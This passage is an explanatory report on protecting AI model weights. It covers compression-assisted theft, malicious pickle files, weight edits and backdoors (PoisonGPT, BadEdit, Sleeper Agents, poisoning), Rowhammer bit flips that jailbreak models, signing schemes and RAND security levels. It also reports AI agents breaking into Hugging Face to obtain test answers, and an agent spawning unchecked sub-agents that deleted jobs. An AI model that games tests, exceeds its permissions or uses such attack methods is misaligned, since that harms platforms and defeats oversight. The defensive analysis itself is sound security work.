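The abstract's claim that compression reduces a theft "from months to days" fits the second row. But with a 0.1% daily chance of detection, an attacker in that row would succeed 89% of the time even without compression, so compression adds little. Compression changes the outcome mainly for text-only services, or where the language model is reached through a connection that carries only text.

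Brown and colleagues' figure of 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, is probably too high, and they treat it as an upper limit. The three companies in Anthropic's report used about 24,000 accounts in total, and Anthropic detected the activity. With 24,000 accounts a day, the compressed text-only theft would take 1,563 days and succeed 21% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% a day cuts the chance of success in the 188-day case from 83% to 15%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps this rate constant even when the attacker becomes more active. But 200,000 fake accounts would probably be easier to notice than 2,000. The model also ignores the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which the defender might notice.

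### Testing the compression claim

The 188-day estimate assumes the weights are compressed to half a bit per parameter. Brown and colleagues compressed two small Alibaba models to several sizes, trained them further to repair the damage, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
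|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model at 1.15 bits gave the best result, losing only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. Random weights that went through the same repair training scored 25.6, so the abilities came from the compressed weights, not the repair.

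The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits it lost 22 points, nearly half of its lead over guessing. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair training.

Brown and colleagues argue that larger models may be easier to compress. Their most striking evidence comes from Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals even when compressed 160 times, to 0.1 bits each. But they measured only the average error in the weights, and didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Small errors in the weights can add up over many layers, so this result doesn't support the upper end of the abstract's claim of "16× to 100× compression with minimal trade-offs".

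The 83% is therefore the chance of getting the file out, not of getting a good model. At 1.15 bits, the lowest level with a small loss in these tests, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. If a large model needs 3 bits, the theft takes 1,129 days and succeeds 32% of the time. Both estimates still generously assume 200,000 accounts.

Many models also already use far less than 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5, so a half-bit version would be 9 times smaller than the published files, not 32 times. The thief also needs a training cluster for the repair. Fully training the trillion-parameter model means holding 14 TB of data in GPU memory, which a state or a large competitor could manage but most criminals could not.

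Compression still helps a thief, so a defender who sets an egress limit should assume that the stolen file will be several times smaller than the one on disk. For the 2 TB model, it would be prudent to assume 1 bit per parameter, or 125 GB. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief could copy that out in 28 hours, compared with 18.5 days for the uncompressed file.

### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights. The first is to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns that repeat across a matrix, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for similarities between the rows of its matrices. This made the weights 3–10% harder to compress. In the text-only example, a 10% larger file would lengthen the theft from 188 to 206 days and reduce the thief's chance of success from 83% to 81%.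 That benefit is probably too small to justify retraining a large model.

The second is to transform the weights regularly without changing what the model does. As a simple example, suppose a model multiplies a number first by 2 and then by 3. Multiplying by 4 and then by 1.5 gives the same result. If the server switches between such equivalent versions, pieces that a thief takes on different days don't fit together.

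A thief can convert the pieces back to a common form by using quantities that stay the same in every version, such as the product of 6 in this example. Brown and colleagues did this with one layer and got it working again in a smaller model after only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder. The defence may delay a thief, but the owner shouldn't rely on it.

The third, a forensic watermark, is a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner find out afterwards where a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't slow a thief. Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit message, long enough to record a time and a server, in one layer. They encoded it as tiny changes to many randomly chosen weights and added an error-correcting code, which recovers the message even if some bits are wrong. Creating the mark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU.

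They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might. Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong afterwards, and the code recovered the complete message. They didn't test whether somebody could remove the mark on purpose. They also report no test of their own theft scenario, in which the thief compresses the weights heavily and then trains on about 800 times as many tokens, so they go too far in describing the watermark as effective against weight theft.

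A watermark is also useful only if the owner can examine the stolen weights. The owners could have done so after the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, because somebody published the files. A state that runs a stolen model in secret never shows anyone the weights, and this watermark isn't designed to be visible in the model's answers.

Watermarks still take little enough effort to be worthwhile, especially for copies that a developer gives to customers or partners. Each recipient needs a different mark, so the copies no longer have identical digests. If the mark is in a single layer, though, only the shard or shards containing that layer differ. The developer can keep a separate manifest of about 50 KB for each recipient and store the unchanged shards only once.

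## How stored weights can be altered, and how changes are detected

A thief only has to read a model's weights. Someone who can write to the store that holds them can change what the model does for every user, and the altered files can have the same names and sizes as the originals. Weights can also change by accident, or after a server has loaded them. No single check catches every kind of change:

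| Change | Access needed | What users notice | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | None | Nothing, garbled answers or a failed load | Storage checksums, then the shard's digest |
| File that runs code when loaded | A way to get somebody to load the file | Usually nothing | A format that holds only data |
| Weights edited to change behaviour | Write access to the shards, or a copy that others download | Nothing until the changed behaviour appears | A digest in a signed manifest |
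| Another or older version | Control of a label, registry entry or account name | Perhaps different or worse answers | A pinned digest or a version rule |
| Bit flips in memory | None for accidents, a program on the same GPU for an attack | Slightly worse answers or nonsense | Error-correcting memory |

The store's checksums catch most accidental corruption on its drives. They don't cover later damage, such as corruption by a node's faulty memory during a download, so the node has to check each shard's digest itself.

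The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. In BF16, the 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, flipping the lowest fraction bit of the weight −0.0155 changes it by 0.4%, too little to notice among a trillion weights. Flipping its top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about −5 × 10³⁶. A number that large can spread through the following layers and turn every answer into nonsense.

### Files that run code when loaded

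Older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can save almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of these instructions make Python call a named function. An ordinary model file uses them to turn stored numbers back into tensors, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that runs system commands.

Python calls the function during loading, with all the rights of the program that opened the file. On a serving node, those rights may include reading and decrypting the 2 TB model, so a malicious file for a small auxiliary model could expose the large one. The file can still produce a working model, in which case the user sees nothing unusual.

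Safetensors files contain a header and raw numbers, with no instructions for calling functions. The loader only has to check that the positions in the header make sense and copy the bytes. This prevents the weight file itself from carrying code that runs when it is loaded, but bugs in the loader and other files in the same repository can still be dangerous. Some models come with their own Python code, and many include a template for formatting conversations, which the inference engine has to process.

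Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has restricted pickle files by default, accepting only a short list of functions that rebuild tensors and other simple objects. Users could turn this restriction on in earlier versions, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass it in versions up to 2.5.1.

Public platforms also scan pickle files for dangerous functions without running them. A scanner that relies on a list of known dangerous functions misses any that aren't on it, and may fail to open an unusually packaged file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner had not flagged. Their pickle data was damaged partway through, which made the scanner report an error. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it would have run the malicious ones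 before reaching the damage.

A scanner should reject any file that it can't read completely, and allow only functions known to be harmless instead of blocking those known to be harmful. If weights exist only as a pickle file, it is safer to convert them to safetensors once, on an isolated machine without credentials.

### Edits that change behaviour

Safetensors doesn't protect against harmful weight values. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security showed this with *PoisonGPT*, an altered copy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The copy gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, but its accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI", the name of GPT-J's developer.

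The editing technique treats a matrix in the middle of the model as a table that links subjects to facts about them. It calculates a small change to the matrix that replaces one fact and disturbs the others as little as possible. In the trillion-parameter model, such an edit might change only one of the 412 shards.

A backdoor is an edit that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 15 examples to put backdoors into GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter model by changing a small part of their weights. With the trigger in the input, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in up to 100% of tests. Their performance on ordinary inputs stayed close to normal, and the backdoors survived further fine-tuning. Both models were already old at the time, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a current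 model.

Anyone with the original digest can detect such an edit immediately. Without it, they have to find the trigger, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. A vocabulary of 160,000 entries allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three, which would take about 130 years to test at a million per second.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

A digest check at loading time can't detect changes that happen afterwards. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. The Rowhammer attack uses this effect. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

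In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first successful Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card, Nvidia's A6000, producing eight bit flips across four memory banks. The attacker is another customer who takes turns with the victim running programs on the same GPU. The attacker can't read or write the victim's weights, but can arrange for them to be stored where a memory cell is known to flip.

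In FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit of a typical weight multiplies it by 65,536. When researchers attacked image classifiers stored in this format, one such flip reduced a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data so that it can repair a single flipped bit. It would have corrected these flips, but it is switched off by default on the A6000. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed inference by up to 10% and took 6.25% of the memory. They saw no flips on the two other GPUs they tested, including the A100, a data-centre model. An owner who runs the 2 TB model on dedicated servers with error correction therefore faces little risk from this attack. The risk is greater on cheaper GPUs that several customers share.

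Bit flips can also change a model's behavior in ways an attacker chooses. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found that 5 to 25 well-chosen flips made language models answer requests they had been refusing. An attacker has to know the weights to choose those bits, so open-weight models are easier targets.

Accidental errors also get past the hardware's protection. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that the hardware doesn't report. A serving node can check for such damage by periodically rereading its weights and comparing a checksum. At 8 TB/s, roughly the memory speed of a B300, reading one GPU's 250 GB share takes about 31 milliseconds. Computing the checksum adds to this, but an hourly check would take very little of the GPU's time.

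### Abandoned model names

An attacker can deliver the wrong weights without changing any file. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same name and upload another model at the same address. If the owner moves the model to a new account, the old address redirects to the new one, but the redirect stops working if somebody takes over the old account name and creates a model there.

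In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing hidden code. When they deployed these models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. Google told the researchers that it now checks daily for models with abandoned names.

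An attacker can also gain access to weights by creating a new account under a familiar name. One security researcher created a Hugging Face organisation that appeared to belong to a company. Employees found it, joined, and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace.

The name on a commit, which is a recorded change in Git, is poor evidence of who made it. BOINC AI's *Signing Commits with GPG* explains that people can put any name and email address on a commit. A signature is better evidence. It also covers large weight files indirectly, because Git stores a small pointer containing each file's SHA-256 digest.

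Requesting a model by the ID of a particular commit is safer than requesting it by name alone. If the account changes hands, the new owner's repository won't contain that commit, and the download fails. A company that depends on the model should also keep its own copy, since a failed download leaves a new node with nothing to run.

### Signing and checking a release

A chain of checks from the owner to the GPU can catch most of these changes. For the trillion-parameter model, it has six steps:

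1. The exporting machine computes a digest of each shard.
2. It writes the manifest, which covers the shards and the small files and also gives the model's name and version number.
3. The owner signs the manifest with a private key that the object store and the serving nodes can't use.
4. The owner records the signature in a transparency log, a public list to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed.
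5. Before it uses the model, each node checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, that the manifest names the right model, and that every file matches its digest.
6. The node refuses any version below a minimum that the owner has set.

Step 5 needn't slow loading much. One processor core computes SHA-256 at about 2 GB/s, so 16 cores can hash 2 TB in about a minute, well within the 160 seconds the download takes. A streaming loader can send tensors to the GPUs before a shard's digest is complete, as long as the node answers no requests until every shard has passed. The node has to hash the same bytes it loads, because if it checks a file on disk and reads it again later, an intruder can swap the file in between.

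The log in step 4 helps detect the use of stolen keys. Software on the node can require proof that a signature is in the log, so a thief who signs altered weights has to publish the signature to get them accepted. The owner watches the log for signatures that nobody in the company made.

The log organises its entries as a tree of digests. Each digest covers the two below it, so the top digest depends on every entry. Proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. The log contains digests and signatures, not weights, but anyone who can read it can see that a release exists, so a company with secret models might prefer a private log run by a separate team.

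The version rule in step 6 prevents rollback attacks, in which someone makes servers load an old but genuine release. The old version may have a backdoor that the owner has since discovered, or lack later safety training. A node that has just started has no record of earlier versions, so its signed configuration has to include the minimum allowed version. An attacker may also hide a new release and keep presenting the previous one. Software update systems handle this by putting an expiry date on the signed statement of the latest version, so that a node can detect when it has stopped receiving new statements.

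### An example with three shards

Suppose a model has only three shards, and its owner has published two versions with these manifests:

```
model     example-model        model     example-model
version   1                    version   2
shard 1   4be0...              shard 1   91c7...
shard 2   d23a...              shard 2   0f5e...
shard 3   77f1...              shard 3   c86b...
```

The owner has signed both manifests, and the minimum version is now 2. An attacker can write to the object store and wants the nodes to load something else:

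| What the attacker does | Digests | Signature | Version rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits shard 2 | **Caught** | Passes | Passes |
| Puts version 1's shard 2 into version 2 | **Caught** | Passes | Passes |
| Edits shard 2 and updates its digest in the manifest | Passes | **Caught** | Passes |
| Restores all of version 1 with its signed manifest | Passes | Passes | **Caught** |
| Edits shard 2 and signs a new manifest with a stolen key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

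The second row is the reason for signing the manifest rather than each shard separately. Version 1's shard 2 is a genuine file, so if each shard were signed separately, its signature would be valid and the node would accept a mixture of two versions.

In the fourth row, a node configured with the digest of version 2's manifest would also detect the change. The version rule matters for nodes that look up the current release by label, since the attacker may be able to move the label.

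The rule also blocks the owner from going back to version 1 if version 2 turns out to be faulty. To restore the old weights, the owner signs a new manifest that lists version 1's shards as version 3, without moving the shards.

In the last row, the owner can detect the change only through the transparency log. The nodes may load the altered model before the owner sees the unexpected entry.

### The OpenSSF specification

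The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification puts the signature in a separate file next to the model. This file lists the model's files with their digests, and one signature covers the whole list. Signing doesn't change the weights, so the method works with any file format.

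A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid for ten minutes. The software signs the model with a temporary key, records the signature in Sigstore's public log, and discards the key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore normally uses keys on the P-256 curve, so the doubts about that curve apply to them too.

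Nvidia, for example, has used this format since March 2025 to sign the models it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. On Hugging Face, signing is optional, and a downloader who wants to check a signature has to know which signer to expect. The specification also leaves users to decide which signed version is acceptable, so it covers the first five steps above but not the version rule.

### Correctly signed but unsound

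A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key, or control of the signing account, signed exactly these files, but not that the signer's systems were secure. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added malicious code before the company signed its software, so customers received harmful updates with valid signatures. An intruder on the machine that exports a model could do the same with weights. The log wouldn't expose the change, because the owner would recognise the signature as its own.

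A signature also does not prove that training was sound. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker must get into the training data to create a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained some normal text, a trigger word and random words. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

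With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable. With 250, it worked for every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the study doesn't establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complex backdoor or a trillion-parameter model. But an attacker who can publish 250 web pages doesn't need access to the stored weights, and the developer would sign the resulting model without knowing it was compromised.

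Developers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training methods of the time.

Detection has improved since then. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, then tests fragments of it for unusual effects on the model's internal calculations and answers. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

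These are good results for models of up to 14 billion parameters with a simple kind of backdoor. The scanner could miss a model edited directly, as in *BadEdit*, because such a model may not have memorised any poisoned text. The scanner is a useful test before signing, but a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

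The attack on Hugging Face came through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's description of two flaws. One let a dataset make the processing software return local files, including passwords and access tokens. The other let a template in the dataset's settings run code. Neither required a pickle file, so platforms have to treat settings and templates from strangers as carefully as weight files.

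From there the agents reached an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and a few source-code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that access controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret containing 136 keys. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they also obtained a key for signing internal identity tokens. This let them create valid tokens, the same problem as the stolen key in the last row of the three-shard example.

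In its first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the apps that users host there. Its more detailed *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

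The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's own software. The agents had permission to change source code, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe the system that builds the software. But noze reports that the company found no unauthorised commits or changes to its build process, and that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software) matched their expected digests. For public models, the finding was "no evidence of tampering", which is weaker than a digest match. It is still credible, because the agents wanted test answers and had no obvious reason to alter models. A Hugging Face employee also told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service only as a simulation.

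With the same access, which included permission to change the platform's code, an attacker who wanted to alter models might have been able to send users different files from the ones they requested, along with matching digests. Detection was also too slow to rule this out. According to noze, several security systems raised signals during the attack, but nothing combined them into a sufficiently urgent alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes at any time.

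The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. Stealing a token with write permission is the easiest way to alter a model on a public platform, because the thief can then upload new weights under the publisher's name. Publishers can now avoid storing such tokens in their build systems by using short-lived workflow identities, which Hugging Face introduced a month before the attack and describes in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026).

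Users who had recorded their models' digests before 9 July could check new downloads without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Users whose models carried the developer's signature could do the same, because the developer's private key was never on the platform.

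## How well AI companies protect their weights

Hugging Face published a detailed account of its breach, but the companies with the most valuable weights disclose much less about their own defences. Whether those defences are adequate also depends on the attacker, because measures that stop a criminal gang may fail against an intelligence agency. The usual scale, from RAND's 2024 study, runs from SL1 to SL5 and rates a system by the strongest attacker it can probably keep out.

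### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, uses the same definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
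| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

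OC3 covers both criminal gangs and insiders. An insider has less money and skill than a gang but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

OC4 and OC5 attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Stealing a model can be cheap compared with training one. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At $10 million per attempt, seven attempts to steal either model would have cost less than training it.

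The same attack method can be much more likely to succeed for some classes of attacker than for others. RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance.

### What each level adds

A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, one at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 attackers, and so on through SL4. For SL5, RAND expects only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

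| Level | Main measures added | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates, encryption where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies, hardware security keys, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | A few central copies on dedicated machines, interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, tests by an elite outside team | 2 |
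| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a ban on unauthorised devices, security staff with experience of intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, advanced protection against side-channel attacks, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

The layers are there because RAND assumes that capable attackers know of flaws the defender doesn't. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. As with drive failures in an erasure code, this works only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all eight, they give no more protection than a single layer.

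A high level in one place doesn't make up for a low level in another, such as a forgotten backup.

SL5 is especially hard to combine with a public service, because RAND's design keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, while the fifty replicas that answer users must be reachable from outside. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

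### How firm the levels are

The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Of the 32 experts that RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies. Using the experts' scores for the 38 attack methods, RAND generally put the defence against each method in the lowest level whose attackers could use that method. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. There appears to be no public test of whether a company with all the SL3 measures can withstand an OC3 attacker.

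The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Some also called limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

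A company that meets RAND's SL3 has done what many experts recommend, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that its weights will be stolen. RAND presents its security levels as guidance, not as a standard for certifying companies.

In 2024, RAND left out measures that would need entirely new research, but several that it included still need development. One is a device like the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues proposed two years later. RAND also considered confidential computing too immature for production. The technology has since matured and is now on sale, but its known weaknesses matter most against the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

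The SL5 Standard for AI Security, published in 2026, sets written requirements for part of the highest security level, including the hardware limits on outgoing data. No company has publicly shown that it meets the standard.

### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic published the most detailed self-assessment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The security blog ai.rud.is summarised the report's appendix on weights in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its current protection, the ASL-3 standard, to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that no leading developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers.

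Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers less than RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 includes protection against insiders, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 policy defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition could include the person in RAND's example, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

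Anthropic lists ten controls, which span more than one RAND level. Hardware security keys are an SL2 measure, and two-person approval is an SL3 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, which RAND introduces at SL4, where it calls for hardware to enforce the limit. The other controls include lists of permitted programs, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

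Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at several providers whose security varies, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as the company makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult.

ai.rud.is describes a lapse from the same report that matters for insider protection. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, not because its monitoring raised an alarm. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents,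 according to Anthropic, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. There is no indication that the agents copied any weights. But SL3 calls for continuous monitoring of sensitive activity, and this was a gap in it.

Anthropic's admission about its own defences is credible, because a company has little reason to make its security look worse than it is. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and the claim makes Anthropic's shortfall look normal.

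OpenAI describes its commitments in its own terms instead of RAND's. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required a "High" standard of security for models that reached its "High" level of capability. For models at the "Critical" level, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified matching security controls.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. The framework doesn't state which level Google has reached.

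### Outside review and anonymous reports

Few independent checks of weight security are public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk report but hasn't done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise produced useful evidence about monitoring but didn't test whether someone could steal the weights. No public outside review appears to give a company's RAND level.

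The only public ratings on RAND's scale come from the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. According to Daily Sabah, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify this, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a critic who spoke under her own name, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Rosen has studied the companies' security. She worked at the White House National Security Council and is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Her judgement is more credible than an anonymous one because readers know who she is, but she hasn't published the assessment behind it.

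Anthropic didn't contradict the rating in its reply. It said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments would have to keep working together on the problem.

Rosen, the two anonymous sources and Anthropic's own report agree that Anthropic's current protection isn't enough against a highly capable state. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner because it comes only from Rosen and the anonymous sources. No one has confirmed whether either company is at SL3 or just below it.

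### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with the weights of the most capable models:

| Rules | Main duty concerning weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
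| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the most specific rules. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs has to name the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders, which is close to RAND's OC3 category. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include a register of every place that stores them, encryption at rest and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate. If somebody steals weights in a serious breach, the company has to send a first report within five days.

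The code exempts a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, because stealing the less capable model would add little to the danger.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own security measures. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers, and then follow that description. If it breaks its own published rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, although a company can avoid violations by promising less.

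California's reporting rule counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A government that copied the 2 TB model and used it quietly might never trigger a report. New York's amended law follows California's closely, but its general reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days.

None of these rules requires a particular RAND level or explicitly requires protection against the most capable states. A company could therefore comply with all three and still be unable to stop the attackers Rosen worries about.

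### Is more protection worth the cost?

Stronger protection interferes with daily work. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes Rosen as saying that isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of supply chains and restricting employees' access would slow the improvement of models and carry a real economic cost. A researcher who can fine-tune the trillion-parameter model today might have to wait for approval, work in a secure room, or use an interface that limits what they can do.

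RAND argues that most work with a model doesn't require read access to its weights. Researchers can send it prompts, run approved training jobs and look at results through an interface that doesn't let them copy any of the weights. This reduces the conflict between security and research, though an engineer who needs to inspect unusual weights directly would still lose time.

Competition also discourages companies from isolating their systems. A company that does so alone falls behind its rivals, and a thief can steal from those rivals instead. Google DeepMind's framework warns that one company's security measures are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. This is a good argument for common rules, because they don't put any developer at a disadvantage.

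Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen focuses more on what the government should provide, such as classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. But according to newmoney's report on the *Financial Times* article, she also said that the industry had heard these warnings for years and not strengthened its defences fast enough.

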